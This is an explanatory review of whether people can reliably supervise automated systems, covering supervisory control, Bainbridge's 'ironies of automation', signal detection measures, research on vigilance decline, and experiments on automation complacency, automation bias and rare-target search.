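# Can humans reliably supervise automated systems? Monitoring failure, vigilance decline and the Boeing 737 MAX

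## What a human supervisor of automation is asked to do

In human supervision of automation, a machine does a task while a person watches, ready to step in when something goes wrong. Airliners, power stations, chemical plants and partly automated cars depend on this arrangement. Engineers who judge such a system safe often count on the person to notice and correct the automation's occasional failures. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have been testing parts of that expectation since the 1940s.

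Engineers call the arrangement supervisory control, by analogy with managing staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, explains the analogy. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The operator of an automated plant deals with a computer in much the same way. In the strict sense of the term, the computer "closes the loop", meaning that it repeatedly reads its own sensors, works out a correction and makes it without waiting for anyone. The person sets the starting conditions, watches, and adjusts or overrides from time to time. Some of the early work concerned remotely operated machines, such as the undersea vehicles reviewed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978).

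Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator with an attendant. The doors close by themselves, but if the attendant sees a passenger about to step in, he or she presses the "door open" button. The attendant can see everything needed to make the decision, and pressing one button fixes the problem.

Supervising a nuclear power plant is harder. In extreme abnormalities, the plant's electronics start the main emergency measures, such as high-pressure coolant injection, and the operators take the follow-up actions. The operators manage less threatening failures entirely themselves. They cannot look into the reactor, so they have to infer its condition from instruments. As Sheridan and Hennessy point out, nobody can be aware of everything happening in such a system at once. Its layered design hides detail from operators, which is efficient in normal operation but a serious handicap when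 they have to work out what state an abnormal plant is in.

The reason for keeping a person there, by the same account, was the prevailing belief in 1984 that people coped far better with non-routine circumstances than any computer-based controller, partly because engineers could not write down the equations or the goals for those circumstances. So the supervisor's main job is to handle the circumstances that nobody could specify in advance.

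### Four steps and a clock

In *Automation*, Sheridan divides supervision into planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. When the automation fails, monitoring, diagnosing and intervening decide the outcome. The supervisor must notice the failure, diagnose it, and intervene by choosing a response and carrying it out.

The elevator attendant does all four steps at a glance. In a control room, an operator can complete one step and fail at the next. They may hear an alarm but not know which pump set it off, or identify the pump and then pick the wrong valve. The crews of the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 noticed trouble at once but had difficulty with the later steps.

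The four steps also share one clock. The time budget is the time between the first sign of a failure and the point after which nobody can correct it, and the supervisor succeeds only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to choose + time to act < time budget.

In an invented example, an operator has 40 seconds to correct a fault. The operator needs 8 seconds to notice it, 20 to diagnose it, 5 to choose a response and 10 to carry it out. The total is 43 seconds, which is too late, although no single step looks slow. A better alarm that cut the noticing time to 3 seconds would bring the total to 38, soon enough to save the system, without making anyone better at diagnosis. But if 38 seconds is the average, operators will still often take longer than 40.

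The time available to respond to a failure varies enormously between systems, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge tied the choice of safeguard to it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She considered manual shutdown workable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For a failure that runs its course within a few seconds and gives no warning, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, however expensive; if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. In between, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses practised until they are second nature. This requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator and enough knowledge of how the system fails to be sure the drills cover every category of failure.

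The chance of success shrinks along the chain as well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supervisor notices 90% of failures, diagnoses 70% correctly and completes the right action in time on 90% of occasions. (The last figure lumps choosing and acting together.) If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.567, or about 57%.

Three respectable-looking figures produce a supervisor who fails more than four times in ten.

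The steps are seldom independent, though. Someone who notices late has less time to diagnose, and a broken sensor that sets off several alarms at once may make a failure easy to notice but hard to understand. With the same three success rates, the overall figure could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, to 70%, if noticing and acting fail only when the diagnosis would have failed anyway. It is therefore safest to measure the whole process, from first sign to completed correction, but most experiments on supervision measure only one step.

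### Telling a failure from normal running

The first link, noticing, can be described with signal detection theory, a well-developed account of how people tell two states of the world apart using imperfect evidence. Heeger's lecture notes *Signal Detection Theory* introduce it with the example of a radiologist searching a CT scan for a tumour. For the supervisor of a machine, the "signal" is a real failure and the "noise" is normal running, including its harmless fluctuations. Four outcomes are possible, depending on whether there is a failure and whether the supervisor judges that there is one.

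| | Supervisor reports a failure | Supervisor reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Automation has failed | Hit | Miss |
| Automation is working | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real failures that the supervisor reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal occasions that the supervisor reports as failures. These two rates determine the rest of the table, since every failure that is not a hit is a miss.

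The theory assumes that on each occasion the observer forms an impression of how wrong things look. This impression is usually strong during a failure and weak during normal running, but a failure sometimes gives a weak impression, and normal running sometimes gives a strong one by chance. Because of this overlap, no observer can be right every time. The observer sets a threshold, called the criterion, and reports a failure when the impression exceeds it.

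Lowering the criterion catches more failures and raises more false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. To get more hits and fewer false alarms together, the overlap itself has to shrink, and the measure of that is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"): the distance between the averages of the two ranges, in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

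d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The value c is the location of the criterion. It is zero if the observer leans neither way, positive if they are reluctant to report, and negative if they are ready to report.

Suppose a supervisor detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of normal cases. On the standard normal curve, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.05) = −1.64. Then d′ = 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.49 using unrounded values, and c = −½ (0.84 − 1.64), or about 0.40. The d′ value means the supervisor distinguishes failures from normal operation rather well, and the positive c means they are somewhat cautious about reporting a failure.

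The percentage of correct answers does not separate the two quantities. The entry on the theory in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, compares two invented people taking a memory test for faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Their memories are about equally good, with a d′ of about 2 for both, but the first scores 84% correct and the second 74% because the second more readily says a face is old.

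The criterion matters a great deal when a machine rarely fails. Suppose the supervisor with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate makes 1,000 checks, one of which coincides with a real failure. On average, this produces 0.8 hits and about 50 false alarms. Control room staff would not tolerate that many false alarms for long. If the supervisor becomes strict enough to raise only about one false alarm in 1,000 checks, with the same ability to tell good from bad, the hit rate falls to about 27% by the formula above. The supervisor is as able and diligent as before, but has adjusted to nearly every alarm being false and now misses most real failures.

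Separating the two quantities also shows a manager what to fix. Better displays may help a person who cannot tell a failing machine from a healthy one, while someone who can tell but hesitates may need different instructions or less blame for false alarms. Detection often falls as a watch goes on, and researchers have argued for sixty years over which quantity is responsible. The observer may also have stopped paying attention and would then miss even an obvious signal, a possibility neither formula captures well. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, points out that such lapses lower hits and false alarms together, which makes them hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

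As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d′ is a pure measure of sensitivity only if both ranges of impressions follow the bell curve and have the same spread, and researchers cannot test either assumption with a simple yes-or-no task. They also cannot calculate d′ when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because the corresponding z is infinite. This is a problem for monitoring studies, where signals are few and many people raise no false alarms. The usual remedies move extreme rates slightly away from 0% or 100%. One adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials with a signal and to the number without. Estimates of d′ based on only a few failures warrant some caution.

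### Bainbridge's ironies

In a 1983 paper that is still the usual starting point for the subject, Bainbridge asked why anyone would give a person the job of supervising automation. She observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system, but then leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them, including some of the things people do worst.

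One of the supervisor's tasks is to watch the automated system. Citing early laboratory studies, Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm must do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure that they will notice, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. "Impossible" is a strong word for what those studies showed, but the practical concern remains even if sustained attention is only difficult.

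The supervisor must also take over control when needed. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, overshooting and waiting to see what happens. Knowledge of the process fades too, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for having run the plant. Operators also need a current picture of what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture, but a supervisor who has to act quickly must do without it. Supervisors are likely to have to take over when something is already wrong with the process, so the task requires more skill than usual from someone who has had less practice.

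Bainbridge thought another problem was more serious. Plant owners install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. A person cannot check a computer's decisions step by step in real time when it weighs more factors, faster and by finer criteria, than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is hard to see why they should rely on that judgement to check it. Good automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

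She still thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, and she proposed regular hands-on control, simulator practice and automation whose failures are obvious. But the best automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, might require the greatest spending on training. She suspected that operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned before the automation arrived.

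*The ironies of human factors* (2025) replies that the field tends to treat variability in human performance as a liability to suppress, even though few of its standard remedies (training, procedures, automation itself) would work if people didn't adapt them to circumstances. The objection is fair, and Bainbridge had made a version of it herself when she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. But it doesn't show that people can monitor automation reliably, because adaptability helps a person who has already noticed the problem and has time to think.

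### What "reliably" could mean

Whether people can supervise automation reliably depends on the standard used to judge them. At least three standards are in use, and the same person can meet one but not another.

The detection rate, the share of failures the supervisor notices, is the easiest aspect of supervision to measure. It means little without the false-alarm rate, since a supervisor who reported a failure at every check would score 100%. It also doesn't show whether noticing a failure made any difference.

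A stricter measure is how often the supervisor completes the correction within the time budget, because this covers the whole chain from detection to correction. A supervisor could detect 99% of failures and still do badly by this measure if half of the corrections came too late.

The accident rate matters most to the public, and it depends on how often the automation fails as well as on the supervisor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a machine has a dangerous failure once every 100,000 hours and its supervisor corrects 57% of these failures, as in the earlier example. One failure then goes uncorrected about every 230,000 hours. A single machine running 3,000 hours a year would have an uncorrected failure about once every 78 years, so its owner may well call the supervision reliable. A fleet of a thousand such machines, with equally good supervisors, would have about 13 a year.

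## How detection declines during long monitoring

A supervisor who would notice a failure in the first minutes of a watch may miss the same failure an hour later. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they began studying it because of radar. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth set out to determine how long airborne radar operators should stay on shift. In his test, described by Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface like a clock hand, taking the same small step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Shalev gives a rate of 12 skips in 20 minutes, or only one movement in 100, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, or one in 150.

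Participants watched for one hour, for two hours, or for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. They missed many more skips after the first half-hour, and their detection stayed low for the rest of the watch. Those who took the break recovered completely. In another version, participants also waited for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. The call also interrupted the monotony, so the experiment cannot show whether the interruption or the encouragement helped. Mackworth told a further group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but this made no difference.

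*The vigilance decrement* reproduces three early curves of detection over time, each from a different laboratory. In all three experiments, about 30 signals appeared an hour and observers knew where to look. In one, detection fell from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it began at roughly 67% and 72% and ended slightly above 50%, one after two hours and the other after 80 minutes. People also become slower to respond. The same review cites a 1958 experiment by McCormack in which response times increased over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes.

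The early evidence was weaker than its reputation. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals to find a general curve for how detection declines over time. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, he found a small decline, nearly all of it within about the first 35 minutes. Detection fell further when the signal involved movement, which he attributed to tired eyes. He had to relax his standards to have any studies to pool. Few researchers had properly measured how well participants could detect the signal before the watch began, and most had given participants little practice. Many had averaged their results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the part of the curve where detection changes fastest.

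Newer tests produce the decline much sooner. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) recommend a test in which people watch a stream of pictures, most shown for 0.8 seconds, and try to spot the roughly one in ten shown for 1.12 seconds. Within three minutes, they start to miss more of the longer ones. Shalev leaves open whether declines over minutes and over an hour are the same phenomenon. Much of the recent evidence about causes comes from short sessions, so it may not fully explain what Mackworth saw.

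### What makes the decline steeper

People tend to monitor less well when events arrive faster. An event is anything the observer has to check, whether or not it turns out to be a signal. Near the end of Jerison's 80-minute watches, which *The vigilance decrement* describes, people detected a larger share of the signals when the gaps between events were longer. In 1965, Jane Mackworth asked people to watch for occasional brighter flashes. Their sensitivity fell during the watch when the ordinary flashes came quickly, but not when they came slowly.

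Parasuraman argued in 1979 that a fast pace reduces sensitivity over time only when the observer also has to rely on memory. He had people listen for 45 minutes to sounds arriving 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listeners heard bursts of noise and had to detect a tone hidden in some of them, so they could judge each sound by itself. Others heard tones and had to detect slightly louder ones, which meant comparing each tone with their memory of the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and pace, but sensitivity fell only among people who relied on memory at the faster pace. *The vigilance decrement* questions whether memory is the critical difference. A slightly louder tone closely resembles the tones before it, and the brain may respond less and less to a repeated sound.

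A larger meta-analysis by See and colleagues in 1995 complicated the rule. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of those conditions. The fall averaged 0.73, with a median of 0.55, on a scale that divides the change by its random variation. As in Parasuraman's work, a faster pace made the loss much steeper when people compared a physical quality, such as brightness, with a remembered standard, but it had the same effect when they judged letters or digits that were all in front of them. A faster pace made the loss slightly smaller when people compared physical qualities that were all in front of them, or compared letters or digits with a remembered standard.

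Faint signals make monitoring harder, and See and colleagues found that as a task becomes more demanding, people's sensitivity is lower overall and declines further. Rare signals seem to have a different effect. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, participants looked at a row of six discs every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger than the rest, which happened on anything from 2% to 36% of occasions. When signals were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them, raised fewer false alarms, and tightened their criterion more as the session went on. Their sensitivity did not change with time.

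Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline during a watch when the signal stays until someone notices it. A warning light that stays on gives a distracted supervisor more chances to see it, but the longer the supervisor takes to notice, the less time remains to respond.

### Less able to see, or less willing to report

Consider again the invented supervisor who catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of normal checks, with a d′ of 2.49 and a c of 0.40. Suppose that after an hour the rates have fallen to 60% and 1.5%. Then

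d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.015) = 0.25 + 2.17 = 2.42

c = −½ (0.25 − 2.17) = 0.96

Sensitivity has hardly changed, but the criterion has more than doubled. This means the supervisor can still tell a failing machine from a healthy one almost as well as before, but is much more reluctant to report a failure.

Almost as soon as researchers had the formulas, they disagreed about whether observers on real watches became less sensitive to signals or only stricter about reporting them. *The vigilance decrement* describes two 1963 papers that reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, but detections did not fall at all in their experiment. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who asked people to spot brief pauses in a sweeping clock hand, found that sensitivity declined. Swets reviewed the accumulated studies in 1977 and sided mostly with Broadbent. Observers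 consistently became stricter over time, and when there was a significant loss of sensitivity, it was about 20%. A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues then suggested that losses of sensitivity were common.

Lapses in attention can distort the estimates of d′ and c. If the original supervisor stops attending for a quarter of the time and reports nothing during those periods, hits fall from 80% to 60% and false alarms from 5% to 3.75%. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.03 and a c of 0.76, although both are unchanged whenever the supervisor is attending.

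Very low false-alarm rates create another illusion. Suppose a better observer has a true d′ of 3.5 throughout and goes from 80% hits to 60% only by becoming stricter. The true false-alarm rate drops from about 0.4% to about 0.06%. But if each part of the watch contains just 49 normal events, the observer will probably raise no false alarms in either part. The usual correction turns zero out of 49 into 0.5 out of 50, or 1%, both times. Leaving the hit rates as they are, the calculated sensitivities are

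early: d′ = 0.84 + 2.33 = 3.17

late: d′ = 0.25 + 2.33 = 2.58

Sensitivity did not change, but the formula gave a drop of 19%, about the size of the losses that Swets described. The false-alarm rate could not fall any further, so greater caution lowered the calculated sensitivity.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that this floor effect had misled much of the field, because modern vigilance tasks are too short or too easy to produce many false alarms. They tested this by asking people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the other group, the stream also included "lures", words for creatures without four legs, which appeared as often as the targets and led to more false alarms. When the researchers counted every response, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. When they counted only responses to targets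 and lures, people still became more reluctant to report a target, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 with theoretical and methodological objections. *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature, and concludes that rejecting sensitivity loss entirely is unwarranted. One experiment with words cannot overturn results from faint tones and flashes. But the floor effect is real. In 2021, Luna and colleagues found that an apparent loss of sensitivity in a large dataset came only from participants whose false-alarm rates were already close to zero.

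In simulations that McCarley and colleagues published the same year, A′, a common alternative to d′, falsely indicated a loss of sensitivity whenever the criterion moved away from neutral. An estimate with the standard correction was robust to low false-alarm rates, but it still provides little information when there are only a handful of events.

### Separating the causes with curves

A yes-or-no task gives the researcher only two numbers, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which are too few to separate the at least four things that may be changing. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley describe a solution in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. The experimenter varies the strength of the signal from trial to trial and plots how often people say "yes" at each strength, which usually produces an S-shaped curve. If observers become stricter, the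 curve moves sideways, because they need a stronger signal before they say "yes". If they lose sensitivity, the curve becomes less steep.

Lapses in attention affect responses at both ends of the range of signal strength. An attentive observer reports the strongest signals almost every time, so a miss suggests that the person was not attending. A "yes" to something that looks nothing like a signal is probably a guess.

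McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last parts of a visual watch in 99 young adults. By the last part, participants had a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, then applied the same method to existing data from 553 people, who mostly judged which way an arrow was pointing but had to respond differently when it appeared slightly above or below its usual position. The criterion and the lapse rate changed during the session, but sensitivity did not. They suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants, who had to hold a standard in memory, had gradually remembered it less accurately, which may explain their lower sensitivity without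 any decline in perception.

A later preprint, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, tested for a loss of sensitivity under conditions chosen to make one likely. Its 356 participants saw pairs of small marks on a noisy background, 40 times a minute, and reported when the gap between the marks exceeded a set value. As the task went on, they became stricter about saying "yes", lapsed more, and guessed "yes" less often when they lapsed. Comparing models gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The preprint also reanalyses data from an earlier study and attributes the apparent loss of sensitivity there to a badly specified model. The result is also a problem for the memory explanation, because participants presumably had to remember the set value to judge each gap.

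Sensitivity therefore seems to decline less in studies with better methods. Studies repeatedly find stricter criteria and more frequent lapses, and Gyles and colleagues attribute most of the fall in raw detections across these studies to the change in criterion. A supervisor with a stricter criterion will mainly miss weak or ambiguous signs of trouble and should still catch an obvious one, but a supervisor having a lapse may miss both kinds.

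### What each explanation predicts

Signal detection theory can describe a stricter criterion, but it does not explain why a monitor would adopt one. Researchers have proposed several theories to explain the decline, and these predict different changes during a watch.

| Explanation | What happens during the watch | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Sustained effort uses up a limited mental capacity | Sensitivity falls, especially on demanding tasks |
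| Mind-wandering | Thoughts drift away from the task | Lapses increase, so even obvious signals go unnoticed |
| Resource control | Capacity stays the same, but less of it goes to the task | Sensitivity falls or lapses increase, and a new reason to attend restores performance |
| Probability matching | The observer learns how rare signals are | The criterion tightens, and hits and false alarms fall together |

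Resource depletion has long been a popular explanation, but recent evidence counts against it more than against the others. A fast, noisy, demanding task should be especially exhausting, yet sensitivity held up in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) adds that depletion does not fully explain why the decline begins so soon, or why a brief break or a change of task reverses it so quickly. Mackworth's telephone message is also hard to reconcile with depletion, because asking someone to try harder does not obviously restore their resources.

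Resource control theory is easier to reconcile with the effect of the telephone message. Thomson, Besner and Smilek, who proposed the theory in 2015, argue that observers keep their capacity but stop directing it at the task. The theory is difficult to test, however, because it is compatible with a loss of sensitivity, a rise in lapses or both. The mind-wandering theory makes a more specific prediction, which the rise in lapses supports. Sharpe and Tyndall object that a related theory, which attributes the decline to automatic responding encouraged by repetition, does not easily explain declines in complex and engaging tasks. Mind-wandering is unlikely to be the full explanation because detection declines in jumping spiders too. *The vigilance decrement* reports an experiment in which the spiders' detection fell from about 57% to 40% over three periods of roughly four minutes each.

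Probability matching explains the change in criterion. On this view, a practised observer ends up making about as many reports as there are signals. Suppose that 36 of every 1,000 checks coincide with a failure. With 80% hits and 5% false alarms, the invented supervisor makes about 29 correct reports and 48 false ones, or 77 altogether, more than twice the number of failures. With 60% hits and 1.5% false alarms, the supervisor makes about 22 correct reports and 14 false ones, or 36 altogether, which matches the number of failures. The apparent decline could therefore be a sensible response to learning that failures are rarer than expected.

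Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this. Participants usually began by reporting too many signals and became stricter as they learned the true rate. Experimenters may have encouraged the early over-reporting because, as Teichner noted, signals were usually much more frequent in the short practice session than in the real one. Some of the classic decline may therefore be participants unlearning what they came to expect in practice. However, Craig's account does not explain lapses, and no other explanation in the table covers all the findings either. *The vigilance decrement* suggests that several of them operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task.

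### Symbolic readings and experienced operators

Many supervisors read legible numbers and messages and have to decide what they mean, rather than watch for faint flashes. Results for this kind of monitoring have been inconsistent. Warm and colleagues reported in 1984 that detection declined over time when people looked for pairs of digits that differed by no more than one, but improved when the rule was more complicated. Other researchers could not reproduce the improvement. Gyles and colleagues also doubt whether signal detection measures suited some of these tasks. Anyone who can read two digits knows whether they differ by more than one, so mistakes are probably slips or guesses, and a calculated loss of sensitivity could be spurious.

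One experiment used a task closer to control-room work. Participants imagined they were cybersecurity officers and saw a set of four three-digit readings every 1.5 seconds. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, but both varied so much that people had to estimate the average of each set. One set in five was malicious. Across the 180 people in the analysis, the share of malicious sets detected fell by about one percentage point over 12 minutes, and the share of normal sets wrongly flagged fell by slightly less. Neither change was clearly different from zero.

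In the underlying model, lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, and people became less likely to guess "malicious" during a lapse, from 70% to 56%. On those figures, lapses caused the average participant to miss roughly 1.5% of signals at the start and 3% at the end. People also became better at estimating the averages, which partly made up for the lapses. Their criterion did not change, although probability matching might predict a shift after practice in which half of the trials were malicious. Participants may have adjusted before they began, because the instructions had warned them that targets would now be less frequent. Gyles and colleagues also kept the watch to a short twelve minutes, partly to stop online participants from dropping out.

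Recent reviews of occupational research are much more pessimistic. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a survey of military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding studies in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes. Lifeguards' detection began to fall after as little as five minutes of continuous scanning. The size of the decline varied with experience, working memory and the number of bathers, but these factors did not eliminate it. Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect vigilance is impossible for anyone, because attention fluctuates with the brain's own rhythms. They acknowledge that elite soldiers can sustain good performance beyond the usual limits, but say that close examination shows even these soldiers falter.

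A system designer needs to know how many failures an operator will miss. The reviews are weaker on this than on the general point that people cannot attend perfectly, which is little help in design. Sharpe and colleagues emphasise effect sizes (partial eta squared) above 0.70, which they take to mean that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. In experiments that test the same people repeatedly, this statistic leaves out stable differences between individuals, so it can be large even when everyone declines by the same small amount.

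Some of the evidence cited for vigilance decline concerns fatigue, such as studies of radiologists who became slower and less accurate after overnight shifts, and of sailors who slept badly and lapsed more often. These findings matter for safety, but a tired radiologist may do badly from the first scan rather than get worse during the session. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, complain that researchers often use "vigilance" interchangeably with arousal and alertness. Here the distinction affects what an employer should change.

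Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that laboratory declines do not transfer straightforwardly to working life, because experienced operators may compensate with their knowledge of procedures and the wider situation. Teichner had already observed that detection tended to decline less in complicated tasks than in simple ones. The lifeguard results suggest that experience does not prevent the decline, but lifeguards scan continuously for something brief and hard to see, whereas control room operators move between displays and can check one reading against another. It seems reasonable to expect some decline among these operators too, but the laboratory percentages are a poor guide to how much.

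Laboratory signals are also far more frequent than real failures. Gyles and colleagues presented a signal about every 7.5 seconds, and Mackworth's pointer skipped about every two minutes. Someone supervising a dependable machine may wait months for a failure.

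## Why rare failures of reliable automation are missed

Pilots and control room operators rarely watch only one display. Automation is partly meant to free them for other work, and the more reliable it is, the more reason they have to focus on that work. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for monitoring an automated system too little and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Experiments on complacency point mainly to how people divide their attention, although the word suggests a fault of character.

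### Watching the automation while doing something else

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants had to steer by hand to stay on a target, keep the fuel tanks at the right levels, and supervise an automated engine monitor, all at the same time. The monitor was supposed to detect and correct abnormal temperatures and pressures. When it failed, participants had to spot and correct the abnormal reading themselves.

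The researchers also varied the engine monitor's reliability. It handled 87.5% of malfunctions at the higher setting and about 56% at the lower one. The setting stayed constant for some participants and switched every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose automation kept changing.

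When people had only the engine monitor to watch, they caught nearly all of its failures, whether or not its reliability varied. This is the main reason for attributing the misses to attention, since people could clearly see the readings and checked them when they had nothing else to do. Steering and fuel management demanded constant action, while the engine gauges usually needed none, so it made sense to spend less time on the gauges. When the monitor's reliability kept changing, people presumably had a reason to keep checking.

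High reliability alone does not explain the result, because the constant group included people whose automation missed nearly half of all malfunctions. They may have decided early on how much checking the engine monitor needed and then seen no reason to change their minds. However, researchers cannot tell where people were looking from a record of which failures they corrected, so the explanation based on attention remained an inference.

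Even in the better setting, the automation failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than a real supervisor would see. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore used only one failure per session in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). About half of the participants who were also doing other tasks noticed it. More of them noticed it when it came in the first 10 minutes of the half-hour session than in the last 10. People who only watched the same complex display noticed it equally often early and late, which again suggests that competing work contributes to missed failures. But detection also fell over time on a simple monitoring task done alone, so the ordinary decline with time on watch played a part too. With one failure per person, the study provided little evidence about how consistently any individual monitors.

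In an earlier study, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested for complacency and found almost none. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each with a label giving its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had a computer aid that pointed out these pairs, but it missed two of the 24, one in the first half-hour and one near the end of the session.

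Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 pairs it missed (two for each of 20 students). Students without an aid caught 36 of the same 40. All the misses in both groups came in the last half-hour. The aid made a clear difference only to how quickly students noticed the first pair it missed. Students with the aid took 28 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for the others. The students had 90 seconds to respond, so the delay did little harm. With less time, some of the slow detections would have been misses.

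Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students stayed alert because the instructions had described backing up the aid as an important part of the job. Their other task, spotting labels in which three Xs had replaced the altitude, probably helped too, because it had them reading the altitudes anyway. In the 1993 experiment, by contrast, steering and fuel management drew people's eyes away from the engine gauges.

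The null result is also imprecise. Near the end of the session, 15 of 20 students with the aid caught the failure, against 16 of 20 without it. By a rough calculation, those numbers are compatible with anything from the aid lowering detection by 30 percentage points to raising it by 20. Thackray and Touchstone urged caution and thought a proper answer might need long field studies with occasional planted failures.

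### Doing what the aid says

An automated aid can also affect what people do when they are paying attention. Automation bias means following an aid's wrong advice (a commission error) or failing to act because the aid gave no warning (an omission error).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared the two errors in a simulated flight task. The participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments, which both groups could see, were always right.

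Students using the computer responded to only 59% of the events it did not report, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the computer made a wrong recommendation that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. All of them could have avoided both errors by reading the instruments.

Omission errors look much like complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats the two as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central role, and it found both in experts as well as novices. Commission errors are harder to explain by attention alone. Some people may have followed the advice without looking at the instruments, but others may have looked and believed the computer anyway. Better displays would help only the first group.

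The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but training did reduce some errors in another experiment. Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, and found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that trained people know to check the aid's advice, but have no cue to check anything when the aid fails to give a warning. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either type of error, presumably because both people relied on the same aid and so neither was an independent check on the other.

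### Searching for what is hardly ever there

People miss rare things even when no automation is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool in a jumble of overlapping, semi-transparent pictures, a task loosely like screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, although the tools were no harder to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

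People who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner. In the same experiment, participants were much quicker to declare a display empty when tools were rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, says the usual explanation combines this early stopping with the stricter criterion seen in monitoring experiments. Early stopping matters just as much when a supervisor checks a panel, because a brief glance may not reach the one abnormal reading.

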